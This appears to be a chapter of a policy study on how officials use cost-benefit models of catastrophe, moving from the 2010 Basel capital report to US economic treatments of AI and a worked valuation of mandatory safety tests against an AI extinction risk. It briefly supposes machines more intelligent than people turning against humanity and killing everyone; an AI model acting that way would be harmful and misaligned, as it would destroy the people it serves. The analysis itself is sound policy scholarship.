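Central banks and supervisors agree on common rules for banks through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. After the financial crisis of 2008, the committee planned to make banks hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. It asked one of its working groups to estimate the long-run effects. Unlike the reactor and virus studies, the resulting report, *An assessment of the long-term economic impact* (2010), could draw on many past banking crises.

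A typical country had suffered a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years, so the yearly chance was about 4 to 5 percent. Across studies, the median estimate of the total loss from a crisis was about 60 percent of one year's output, spread over many years. Cutting the yearly chance of a crisis by 1 percentage point was therefore worth 0.6 percent of output a year. The group assumed that banks would pass the whole cost of holding more capital on to borrowers. Increasing the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets by 1 percentage point would then raise interest rates on loans by 0.13 percentage points and lower output by 0.09 percent.

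The table divides the cost of an extra point of capital, 0.09 percent, by several possible losses. Each result is the smallest reduction in the probability of that loss that would make the extra capital worthwhile.

| Total loss from a crisis, as a share of one year's output | Fall in the yearly chance of a crisis that pays for one more point of capital |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.45 percentage points |
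| 60 percent | 0.15 percentage points |
| 100 percent | 0.09 percentage points |

The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how much capital reduces the chance of a crisis. The group found that raising capital from 7 to 8 percent helped about three times as much as raising it from 10 to 11 percent, but admitted that the rate at which the benefits shrink was very hard to estimate. It concluded that there was "considerable room" to raise requirements, but warned against reading the report as support for a particular level.

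The announcement described the report more ambitiously. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Financial Stability Board, another international body of regulators, presented the report and a companion study as inputs to the new standards. They also used the reports to answer the banks. The Institute of International Finance, a banking association, had predicted in June 2010 that the reforms would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3 percent lower by 2015. According to American Banker's *Reports Dispute Claims New Basel Standards Will Hurt Economy* (2010), the regulators said the reports refuted such claims.

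In September 2010, less than a month after the report came out, the committee's governing body agreed that banks should hold common equity, the strictest form of capital, equal to at least 7 percent of their risk-weighted assets, including a buffer of 2.5 points. The old minimum had been 2 percent. The model had started from a ratio of 7 percent under older and looser definitions, so the two figures are not comparable. The committee had also studied how the rules would affect individual banks, and its members had to compromise. The report may have made them more confident that they could raise capital requirements without serious harm, but there is little sign that it determined the 7 percent figure.

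### Are such figures guesswork?

The Harvard law professor John Coates used the Basel rules as one of six case studies in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015). After the Securities and Exchange Commission lost in court over its economic analysis, some members of Congress wanted judges to demand more numbers. Coates argued that analysts could produce only "guesstimated" figures for major financial rules, not precise and reliable ones.

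Coates gave several reasons for this. Banks and investors change their behavior when the rules change, so the past is a poor guide to the effect of a new rule. Estimating the benefits of bank capital also requires the disputed models of the whole economy that central banks use to set interest rates, and even supporters of cost-benefit analysis do not ask judges to review interest rates. Coates expected that courts requiring such figures would mostly encourage agencies to hide their judgments inside them. Wagner had made a similar argument about toxic chemicals.

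The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl replied, like other defenders of quantification, that regulators who refuse to calculate still have to guess. They also thought cost-benefit analysis suited finance better than most subjects, because data are plentiful and most effects are already measured in money. Sunstein, who sided with them, recommended break-even analysis where regulators know too little for a full estimate.

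Later estimates support Coates on precision, because they vary so widely that a regulator could cite a credible study for almost any capital level between 10 and 26 percent of risk-weighted assets. Economists at the Bank of England put the best level at 10 to 14 percent in 2015, and economists at the Federal Reserve put it at 13 to more than 26 percent in 2017.

But both ranges lie well above 7 percent, even allowing for differences in how the studies measure capital. Posner, Weyl and Sunstein are therefore right that rough numbers can help, because a regulator can use even these wide ranges to decide that banks need more capital. The disagreement between the estimates matters more in court, since the models cannot supply a precise justification for 7 percent if a judge requires one.

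### Why the models fared differently

The four famous cases suggest that the quality of the estimate mattered less than several features of the situation. They cannot establish what makes governments use a model, because there are only four of them and they differ in many ways at once.

Officials who had a duty to act kept using models even when the figures were weak. The NRC had to license and inspect reactors whether or not it knew the chance of a meltdown, so it needed some way to rank dangers. The Basel Committee had promised new standards by the end of 2010. NASA could treat its own study as preliminary until Congress required it to look for smaller asteroids. Even then the search was slow, because the requirement came without a budget.

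The probability of a catastrophe mattered less when the remedy was cheap and had few opponents. Few people lose anything when NASA catalogs asteroids, and the search was worthwhile even if the expected number of deaths was tiny. The Brazilian mayors who adopted reminder letters after a short research session were also choosing a cheap policy that few people opposed. Higher capital requirements threatened banks' profits, and the banks responded with a model of their own. Restricting virus experiments would have cost the government almost nothing, but some scientists would have lost their research, and they disputed the risk estimates in detail.

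Officials could answer only some of their questions from past events. Regulators knew from a long record of banking crises how often crises happen and roughly what they cost, but not how many of them additional capital would have prevented, and the later estimates differ on that number. Astronomers have better evidence because they can count asteroids that have never hit anything. The NRC got similar evidence by studying near-accidents, which are far more common than meltdowns. For Gryphon, there were no past disasters and no good record of near-accidents, and the advisory board's proposal to collect such a record was probably its most useful response to the model.

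Trust in the sponsor mattered most where somebody stood to lose. NASA could expect a larger budget from a favorable asteroid study, but this caused little trouble because hardly anyone opposed the search. The reactor study's sponsor wanted to promote nuclear power, and critics attacked the study from the start. NIH had a similar problem because it commissioned a study of research that it also funded. The Lewis review is the clearest example of a body both sides could accept. Its members included people who had publicly disagreed about the reactor study, and the NRC adopted their findings even though they embarrassed the agency.

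This partly supports the view that how officials receive a number depends on the body behind it. Lewis and colleagues had enough authority to discredit the reactor study's headline number. Although they also recommended that the NRC use the study's method more, the agency's staff became more reluctant to use it until a reactor melted down.

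## How AI figures have been received in government so far

The officials who received the reactor, virus and banking studies had all asked for an estimate of a disaster. American economic officials have so far asked mostly how much AI will add to growth. In the documents discussed here, none of these American officials gives a probability of an AI catastrophe or bases a decision on an economic model of one.

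That finding comes from a search of American documents on the economy and the federal budget. The search did not cover congressional hearings, British or European Union documents, or state rules, and an official may have cited a catastrophe model in one of those. It also did not cover the impact assessment for the EU's AI Act or California's AI rules, which might show how regulators treat AI harms that have no price. The search does not show whether officials who acted on AI in 2026 relied on incidents, test results, company warnings or models.

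### An extinction path at the Dallas Fed

In June 2025, Wynne and Derr, two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, published *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. It charts American income per person since 1870 and extends the line to 2050 along several possible paths. On one, income keeps growing at its historical rate of about 1.9 percent a year. On another, machines become able to produce everything and scarcity ends. On a third, machines more intelligent than people turn against them and kill everyone.

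Wynne and Derr noted that scientists in the field take the danger seriously, but saw "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either extreme. They thought it more reasonable to assume that AI would add 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. Economists at Goldman Sachs had estimated 0.3 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.5, and Wynne and Derr did not explain why they preferred the low end. After ten years, an extra 0.3 points a year makes income about 3 percent higher than it would otherwise be, while an extra 1.5 points makes it about 16 percent higher.

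If extinction counts as an income of zero, a chance of about 3 percent by 2050 would cancel Wynne and Derr's preferred figure, a 3 percent gain in average income. Counting the value of the lives lost would lower that threshold. A lack of empirical evidence does not show whether the chance is above or below 3 percent, so it is a weak reason for an official to set the extinction path aside. But Wynne and Derr were describing future living standards, not advising on safety, and they set aside the path to abundance for the same reason.

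### One question about catastrophe

Charles Jones gave officials more they could use when he spoke at the San Francisco Fed that September, because he had calculated both how much risk was acceptable and how much to spend on safety. He also compared AI with COVID-19, saying that the pandemic had exposed Americans to a 0.3 percent chance of death and that the country had spent about 4 percent of GDP to reduce it. He suspected that the chance of a bad outcome from AI was higher than 0.3 percent, but he had no estimate to support this.

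Huiyu Li, a research adviser at the bank who moderated the event, asked one question about the danger. She suggested that private companies could give up some growth to check their systems before releasing them, and asked what might help, since they find it hard to coordinate. Jones proposed taxing the chips used to train AI and spending the revenue on safety research. He had in mind a tax of ten times the price, because buyers would barely notice a 10 percent tax. He thought the United States and China could agree on such a tax if outside experts could verify it.

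Li then read out audience questions about how many of AI's ideas would be good, how to help workers through the transition, which skills to learn, and why students would still bother to study. Nobody asked Jones about catastrophe, including how likely one was or which of his acceptable levels of risk a government should use. The bank's written summary of the event mentions economic growth but not the risks.

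This is only weak evidence about officials, because Li had time for just a few of the many questions and at least one came from a student. But the bank had advertised the talk as covering AI's risks as well as growth, so questions about risk would have been on topic.

### Three scenarios from a Federal Reserve governor

In February 2026 Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, gave business economists in New York a speech titled *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* He described three scenarios without saying how likely each was.

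If businesses adopt AI gradually, productivity grows about as fast as in the late 1990s or faster, and most displaced workers find new jobs. If AI improves and spreads very quickly, it produces a "jobless boom" in which output soars but much of the population is essentially unemployable. If progress stalls, perhaps for lack of electricity or capital, the main danger is to the financial system rather than to workers, because investors will have paid for data centers nobody needs.

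Barr said in a speech that predictions about AI range from the "utopian to the apocalyptic", and cited Wynne and Derr's article in a footnote. The word "apocalyptic" is his only reference to the extinction path they had drawn. None of his scenarios includes that path, and Wynne and Derr had themselves given him a reason to leave it out.

Barr thought the research so far best fitted gradual adoption, without ruling out something more extreme. Federal Reserve staff later reached a similar view of the present, with Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) finding in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on employment and productivity growth appeared small. Such evidence is useful for judging how fast AI is spreading through the economy. It is very little help in estimating the chance of a rare disaster, just as years of normal operation gave officials little information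 about the chance of a reactor meltdown.

News reports of the speech stressed different scenarios. Axios' *Fed governor Barr* listed all three and reported that Barr thought the evidence best fit the gradual one. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) focused on the jobless boom, under a headline that called it "AI doomsday". An official who saw only that headline could think the Federal Reserve had warned of a catastrophe, although Barr had described mass unemployment in a richer country.

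Barr's choice of scenarios follows from his job. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue high employment and stable prices, and Barr considered what AI's effect on productivity means for interest rates. Faster productivity growth can let wages rise without causing inflation, which is an argument for lower rates. But companies also borrow more to build data centers, and households that expect higher incomes may save less, and both of these push rates up. Barr concluded that the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason to cut rates. He connected an economic account of AI to a decision he had to make, but the risk of catastrophe was not part of that decision.

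### CBO's tenth of a percentage point

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has to assume something about AI because its budget projections depend on economic growth. In its February 2026 outlook, it expected productivity to grow faster as businesses adopted generative AI (CBO, 2026). *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that CBO adds only 0.1 percentage points a year over the coming decade to the growth of total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labor and capital. The figure applies to nonfarm businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the economy. CBO has not published a figure for later years.

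Others soon quoted the 0.1 without these details. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026), from AEI, a conservative research institute in Washington, called it a boost to productivity from 2026 to 2036, which a reader could take for the total over the decade. Lawder and Cowan, writing for Reuters, described it as a boost to GDP of about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) a year. The Center Square, a news service, said it came on top of the 1.1 percent average productivity growth that CBO projects, which already includes it. None of these slips changes the figure much, but they show how quickly people start quoting a headline number without its definition.

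Lawder and Cowan also reported that CBO's small estimate undercut the Trump administration's case for lower interest rates. The administration argued that AI would raise productivity enough to allow lower rates, and Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, had adopted the same argument. People therefore used the figure in a dispute about interest rates, although CBO had produced it to project the budget.

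Some reports did mention uncertainty. Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy* quoted CBO's explanation that businesses take years to absorb new technology. It also reported CBO's view that AI might speed up the development of new products or might only sustain the past two decades' pace of innovation. AEI acknowledged that a larger boost would improve the budget outlook.

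CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that the economy will grow by between 0.5 and 3.9 percent in 2026. That range is 34 times as wide as the yearly boost CBO assumes from AI, and the slides do not mention AI.

A more basic limitation is that CBO aims for the middle of the likely outcomes, as CBO (2026) explained in January. CBO could decide that AI had a 2 percent chance of destroying the economy and leave its central projection almost unchanged, because a small chance of disaster barely moves a middle estimate. Readers therefore can't tell from CBO's silence about catastrophe whether its analysts think the chance is negligible.

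CBO has published alternatives to its central projection, but they have received less attention. *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (The Irish Times, August 2025) pointed to eight "little-noticed" ones. In the central projection, federal debt reaches 156 percent of GDP by 2055. If productivity grows half a percentage point faster each year, it reaches only 113 percent. The article presented this as a possible effect of AI, and this alternative may have been noticed because it supported the writer's hopeful story about the debt.

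### Gains without losses at the White House

The White House's economists published a much wider range of estimates in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President. The chapter collects studies in which AI raises GDP by about 1 to 45 percent, mostly within ten years. Much of the text had appeared in January in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026).

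Investment in AI had added 1.3 percent to GDP at an annual rate in the first half of 2025, and the economists thought this seemed to rule out the lowest estimates in the range. The argument is weak because those estimates are of how much AI will raise output once businesses use it, while the 1.3 percent measures spending on building AI, which can be high even if companies get little from their data centers.

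The chapter mostly leaves out artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do all the intellectual work people do. The economists considered its implications important but "generally outside the scope" of their analysis, though they noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google were all trying to build such AI or something more capable.

They had a reasonable case for doing so, since they wanted to focus on what they could measure, and AI that could do everything would change the economy too much for their usual methods. But they did not apply this limit equally to gains and losses. They reported the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy would grow by 45 percent a year if AI could do every human task, but mentioned no estimate of what such AI might destroy. They did not use the words "catastrophe" or "extinction".

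The administration's growth forecast also has large consequences for the budget. For the president's 2027 budget, the White House (2026) assumed average growth of 3.0 percent a year through 2036, while CBO expected about 1.8 percent. AI can explain at most part of this gap, because the administration assumes that Congress and agencies will carry out its policies, such as deregulation, while CBO assumes that current law continues. The White House estimates that growth one percentage point lower in every year would add $4.3 trillion to deficits by 2036. At that rate, the gap is worth roughly $5 trillion, and even a tenth of a point is worth about $430 billion.

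*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, found that the growth rate had by far the largest effect on projected deficits. Officials therefore have a strong reason to argue about AI's effect on growth, since assuming slightly higher growth makes room for tax cuts or spending. A change in the estimated chance of extinction would have no comparable effect on a ten-year budget projection, so budget officials have no similar reason to ask for such an estimate.

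Some career staff at the Treasury were less optimistic. They wrote a draft analysis warning that the AI industry could be a financial bubble, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The draft, obtained by the news outlet NOTUS, differed sharply in tone from the administration's public statements. Like Barr, the staff were worried about a kind of loss already familiar from earlier booms.

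### A case for insurance without probabilities

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner wrote the fullest advice so far on how the federal budget should respond to AI. Elmendorf directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, so he knows how Congress uses such figures. They considered it "exceedingly difficult" to say how likely each of their four scenarios was, and did not try. Each scenario covers thirty years and adds to the small effect of AI that CBO already assumes.

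| Scenario | Extra productivity growth, points a year | Fewer people working | Who receives the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 | None | The top fifth |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 | 2 percent | The top fifth |
| Owners of capital win | 1.0 | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

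If everyone gains, GDP is about 16 percent higher after thirty years, and federal debt is lower than CBO projects by 39 percent of GDP. Thirty of those 39 percentage points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security benefits rise only with prices after a person retires, so they shrink relative to a fast-growing economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let spending fall behind in this way, because it has kept much of federal spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades.

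An official who ranked the scenarios by their effect on debt would be badly misled. In the scenario where owners of capital gain and millions of people permanently lose work, debt falls even further, by 49 percent of GDP, according to The Center Square. Growth is fastest in that scenario, so the outcome that is worst for most workers looks best for the budget. Elmendorf warned in an interview with the outlet that the budget improves only if the government does nothing about the disruption, which he neither expected nor recommended.

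In the same interview, Elmendorf said he would assume a larger boost from AI than CBO does, but he added, "I don't think anybody can know" the right number. He had seen no sign that Congress was dealing with AI's effects on taxes and spending, although members were debating AI safety and national security. A modest bill that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI had been stuck in a Senate committee since November 2025.

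Dynan and colleagues thought that waiting for better evidence would let Congress aim its response at the problems that actually appear, but that the delay could do harm. When imports from China destroyed many American manufacturing jobs, much of the policy debate came after the damage was entrenched. If AI's gains go mainly to owners of capital, those owners may become powerful enough to block a later response.

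They therefore suggested that Congress consider "insurance", meaning policies that would help in several scenarios and that it could expand quickly. Congress could revive a small version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program that retrained workers who lost their jobs to imports, or start buying modest amounts of company shares for the public. It could also pass a law that would automatically start help for workers if unemployment stayed above a set level.

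This is a good way to act on uncertain figures, partly because the suggested policies are fairly cheap and may be worthwhile even if AI changes little. Workers will keep losing jobs for other reasons, and Elmendorf said he would put training and job placement first because the country has needed them for decades. Dynan and colleagues did not estimate what their insurance would cost if the harsher scenarios never happened, though they thought the cost might be small.

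The argument does not carry over easily to a catastrophe, which they did not discuss. They excluded AI regulation and AI's effects on national security, and all four of their scenarios assume an economy that keeps growing. A measure such as Jones's chip tax would cost a great deal even if the danger turned out to be small, so an official would need at least a rough idea of the probability before adopting it. Triggers are also less useful for a catastrophe. Unemployment rises over months and the government regularly publishes the figures, so Congress can respond after they cross a threshold. An AI disaster that kills most people might give no warning, and a law triggered by the harm would take effect too late.

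## What the evidence predicts for AI catastrophe models

To justify a costly measure against an AI disaster, an official needs some idea of how likely the disaster is. In a hypothetical case, a regulator wants companies to pay for outside safety tests before they release their most advanced AI systems, and an economist estimates the chance of disaster. The tests cost $10 billion a year. They remove a tenth of the yearly chance of a disaster that kills all 340 million Americans, so a 1 percent chance becomes 0.9 percent.

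### What the rule is worth

American agencies price the deaths a rule avoids with a standard figure, the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. At $13 million each, 340 million deaths come to about $4.4 quadrillion. The rule's value in a year is

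$4.4 quadrillion × yearly chance of the disaster × share of that chance the rule removes

If the chance is 1 percent and the share is one tenth, the rule is worth about $4.4 trillion a year, or 440 times its cost. But nobody knows the chance, so the table covers a wide range.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Cut in each person's yearly risk | Value of the rule per year | Value per American |
|---|---|---|---|
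| 0.001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | $4.4 billion | $13 |
| 0.0023% | 1 in 440,000 | $10 billion (break-even) | $29 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | $440 billion | $1,300 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | $4.4 trillion | $13,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | $44 trillion | $130,000 |

The choice between a median and a mean matters even more here than it did for the dam. If an analyst treats every tenfold step in the range as equally likely, the median chance is 0.01 percent and the mean is about 1.1 percent. The rule is worth $44 billion a year at the median and $4.8 trillion at the mean, and it has about a 9 percent chance of being worth less than it costs. Treating the steps as equally likely is convenient but has no data behind it, and the ends of the range are just as arbitrary. A yearly chance of 10 percent, for instance, would make the disaster more likely than not within seven years.

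Economists dispute whether the standard value of a statistical life applies to the loss of everyone. As Resources for the Future explains, the value comes from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If they pay $10 to lower their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, a statistical life is worth $1 million. The $4.4 quadrillion figure extends such payments to the certain death of everyone in the country, and is nearly 150 times annual national output. The rule, however, only changes a risk. At the break-even point, each American in effect pays $29 a year to lower the risk by 1 in 440,000, which is close to the choices behind the standard value. The method breaks down at the top of the table, where the decision is easiest but the money values are least believable, because they make the rule worth more per person than the country produces per person.

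Killing everyone may also be worse than 340 million separate deaths, because it ends all later generations. The calculation leaves them out, along with everyone who lives outside the United States. It also leaves out some possible costs, since the $10 billion covers only the tests. If testing also delayed useful AI at a cost of 1 percent of GDP, or about $300 billion a year, the rule would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 14,000 to break even. Whether testing causes such a delay affects the result far more than whether a life is valued at $13 million or $14 million.

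Fuller models also give large answers that depend on their assumptions. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases it considers, even when future generations are given no weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner would give up 70 percent or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. That result holds for one value of a parameter describing people's preferences. At higher values, the planner would either refuse to build such AI or give up almost everything to avoid the risk.

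### What each reader would see

Suppose the government would also need inspectors, at $200 million a year. Each reader would then get a different account of the same rule.

| Reader | What the reader sees | Likely first impression |
|---|---|---|
| An agency that monetizes | A cost of $10 billion and a benefit of $4.4 trillion, with a range of $4.4 billion to $44 trillion | The rule is an extraordinary bargain |
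| An agency that declines to monetize | A cost of $10 billion and a paragraph about lives | The rule loses $10 billion a year |
| CBO, if the rule became a bill | $2 billion of federal spending over ten years | The bill adds to the deficit |
| A court | The agency's analysis and its critics' comments | The agency could reasonably have decided either way |
| A member of Congress | One sentence in a briefing | Depends on who wrote the sentence |

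Putting a dollar value on the danger helps an agency less than it seems to. At a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, removing another hundredth of the danger is worth about $440 billion a year, so the estimate supports almost any stricter version of the rule. To choose between versions, the agency would need to know how much danger each one removes, which the $4.4 trillion figure doesn't show.

The agency that declines could copy the turbine analysis, in which EPA (2026) rounded costs to three significant figures and gave health benefits no dollar value. An OIRA analyst who reads such a document will find a negative total and will have to decide how much weight to give a paragraph describing the benefits that the total leaves out.

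If Jeff Holmstead, the former EPA official, is right that no court has said exactly how agencies must weigh costs and benefits, a judge would probably accept either analysis. Since the estimates range from a loss to an enormous gain, an agency could defend issuing the rule or refusing to. It would have more difficulty under a law like the one in the benzene case, because it could not use past deaths to show that the risk was probably significant.

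The member of Congress might read that "economists value the rule at $4.4 trillion a year" or that "the rule would cost industry $10 billion a year, with benefits nobody can estimate". An adviser could defend either sentence. Jones's figures have already lost detail in this way. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Gans reports Jones's conclusion as a willingness to pay $100 billion and, in the next sentence, as 5 percent of GDP, about fifteen times as much. In the chapter, Jones says 5 percent could be justified if the danger falls within the next two decades, depending on how well the spending works.

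### What the four views predict

If numbers improve decisions, an agency that accepts the range will adopt the rule or a cheaper version, because acting is justified at nearly every value in the range. It will also fund research on how much the tests reduce the danger. If better evidence later puts the yearly chance below 1 in 44,000, it will withdraw the rule. If an agency published such evidence but kept the rule without giving another reason, that would count against this view. Support for this view is weak in this setting. The best evidence for it comes from Swedish planners, who had to explain every exception, and from Brazilian mayors, whose policy was cheap and already tested.

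Porter argues that officials use numbers to defend decisions. If he is right, the first official to cite an AI catastrophe model in support of a policy would already have chosen the policy and would be under attack for it. Supporters of testing would cite a chance of catastrophe near 1 percent, and opponents would cite a very low one or say that nobody can know. After a change of government, the preferred estimate would change without new evidence. It would count against Porter if an agency commissioned a model on its own initiative and then dropped a popular policy because of the results. The order of events in the histories of ozone limits and the social cost of carbon fits Porter's view better than any other. However, scholars often study such cases because they look suspicious, so the cases do not show how common the behavior is.

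The view that a single figure hides doubt leads to two predictions. First, speeches, hearings and news reports will repeat the $4.4 trillion and drop the range. This is very likely, since it happened to the $21 price of carbon, the comparison of reactors with meteors, and CBO's tenth of a percentage point for AI. Second, officials will make the same decision if a new study keeps the central estimate but makes the range ten times wider at each end. The evidence for this is thin, and the best experiment suggests the opposite, because Vivalt and Coville's participants gave less money to a program with a vaguer estimate. Officials who reacted the same way to a vague estimate of a danger could be making a mistake.

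If authority comes from institutions, agencies will keep estimates like Jones's out of their rules until a body they already rely on adopts one. They will then cite it widely, though the evidence has not changed. A major rule that rested on one professor's estimate, or officials who ignored an adopted figure they were required to use, would count against this view. The record supports a narrower version, in which a number lasts because a procedure requires it. In 2025, CBO's scores lasted for this reason, while the carbon estimates did not last.

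### Uncertainty as a reason to drop the model

An administration that opposed the rule could reject the model without disputing its arithmetic. It could repeat the argument of the 2025 carbon memorandum with much more justification, because the top of the AI rule's range is 10,000 times the bottom.

The argument could also last indefinitely. According to Axios, EPA's condition for pricing pollution again is that its updated models meet "rigorous" standards. Researchers can check a pollution model against hospital records but have no comparable records for an extinction model, so an agency that set the same condition for AI might never have to say that the model had met it.

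This objection can be made honestly. The $4.4 trillion is the product of a guessed probability, a guessed effect and a value stretched beyond its usual purpose, and publishing it could distract officials from better evidence, such as test results. But someone worried only about false precision can still publish the break-even figure of 1 in 440,000, which doesn't require estimating the probability. If an agency withholds that figure too, it either has a different reason or has not thought about it.

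Readers can also check whether officials apply the standard evenly. The White House published a wide range for AI's effect on GDP. An administration that did this but refused to publish a range for AI's dangers would be treating uncertainty as a problem only when it was inconvenient. An official who wants the rule could also misuse uncertainty, by saying that nobody can rule out a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and treating that as evidence that the chance is 10 percent.

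### How AI differs from the earlier cases

AI catastrophe has no past frequency, which is the most obvious difference from other modeled risks but probably not the most important. Officials used the reactor study before any American commercial reactor had melted down, and Congress set an asteroid target without a record of deadly impacts. But those analysts had failure rates for valves and a count of asteroids. For AI, even ordinary losses are poorly recorded. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes data on the frequency and size of AI-caused losses as missing, and proposes a federal incident database modeled on one for aviation.

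The inputs also change quickly. Rasmussen's team spent three years studying reactors whose designs hardly changed in that time. OIRA can take 90 days to review a draft, and an estimate of the danger from AI could be out of date before the review ended. By contrast, the government's current arrangement for testing AI gives officials up to 30 days with a new model before its developer shares it with other trusted partners.

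That arrangement comes from the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed in June. Under the order, security agencies use classified tests to assess what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license. It also does not call for an economic estimate.

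Secrecy removes outside criticism, which was one of the main ways earlier models improved. Public comments led to a higher estimate of the lead rule's benefit to children, and Lewis's group could criticize the reactor study because it was public. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House finished its AI testing framework in August but did not publish the text, and that it classified the tests and thresholds. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the text was still unpublished on September 10. Secrecy also makes the predictions harder to test, because an economic model could influence a classified decision without outsiders knowing.

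Security officials may read a probability differently from economists, since they are used to acting on a threat without first estimating the harm of ignoring it. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman found that these officials were especially prone to believing false statements. This could lead them to overestimate or underestimate the danger from AI, because they might too readily believe either that a system is dangerous or that it is safe.

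The most important factor is probably that no law requires the number. Unlike the officials who had to license reactors or set bank capital, an agency that runs voluntary tests doesn't have to show that the tests are worth their cost. The government can also take stronger action without such an estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

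This could change if Congress made testing compulsory, as some proposals the Congressional Research Service lists would do. An agency would then have to write rules, and a rule as expensive as the invented one would need a regulatory impact analysis. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) requires even formerly independent agencies to send their draft rules to OIRA, so giving the job to one of them would not avoid the review.

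### Influence or neglect

The best reason to expect models of AI catastrophe to do well is that the break-even probability is so low. Officials can approve a rule that breaks even at a yearly chance of 1 in 44,000 without agreeing on whether the chance is 0.1 or 10 percent. NASA's asteroid search was easy to justify for the same reason. Economists may also agree more on the general conclusion than they did on carbon. Chevalier (2025) discusses Jones's work in *Existential AI risk* and calls its core message "incontrovertible".

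Government has also collected loss estimates for disasters that have never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes a Treasury program that backs up private insurance against terrorism. Each year the Treasury invents an attack and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. At least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole program costs $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and his coauthors want a similar exercise for AI.

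Their proposal would give officials a regular procedure and a source experienced in pricing losses, both of which helped earlier numbers stay in use. But the insurers take the attack as given and estimate only the damage, which is the least uncertain input in the invented rule, and nobody would insure against human extinction. The exercise would be more useful for smaller disasters. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, reports that the company's draft bill sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Insurers could price events of that size, and officials might eventually learn how often such events happen.

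One reason to expect officials to ignore catastrophe models is that they have so far responded to what a particular AI system could do. Carpenter and colleagues recount that in April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve gathered leading banks to discuss Anthropic's new model Claude Mythos. An expected loss of trillions of dollars is more abstract, and it is not obvious who should act on it. Chevalier points out that Jones does not specify who should do the spending, and every country would benefit if another one paid.

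Very large numbers may also have little effect. If officials responded to the AI rule as the federal employees Toma and Bell studied responded to ordinary programs, they would treat a ten-thousandfold difference in value as a twentyfold one. Nobody has tested officials on differences that large, and some might decide that a benefit of $44 trillion must be a mistake.

Officials seem more likely to neglect the models while American policy relies on voluntary tests and security agencies, because no one has to produce or answer an economic estimate. If Congress required testing, agencies and companies would both need numbers to argue over the rule. Most of the evidence suggests that they would use the models to defend positions they already held, although an estimate that OIRA had to approve could still rule out some poor versions of the rule.

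### Presenting the estimate

Many readers will see only the summary, as happened with the reactor study, so the summary should include the reason for doubt. For the AI rule, it could read, "The rule costs about $29 per American each year and pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone by at least 1 in 440,000. No data show whether it does."

As with the airport scanners, an analyst should also show how the threshold depends on how well the measure works.

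| Share of the danger the tests remove | Yearly chance at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|
| One half | 1 in 220,000 |
| One tenth | 1 in 44,000 |
| One hundredth | 1 in 4,400 |
| One thousandth | 1 in 440 |

An official who thinks the tests achieve almost nothing can see from the last row that the rule would be justified only if the yearly risk were above 0.2 percent. The table also shows that research on whether tests catch dangerous systems would help, since evaluators can study this much more easily than the chance of extinction.

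Experiments with officials give some support for showing them two options side by side and working out the per-person figures for them. An analyst could compare the AI rule with a cheaper version, or with a program against pandemics, and show the yearly cost and the reduction in each person's risk for both. Giving the rule's value at both the median and the mean would also stop either side from quoting one as the only answer. Effects without a price, such as the loss of future generations and delayed benefits from AI, belong next to the total.

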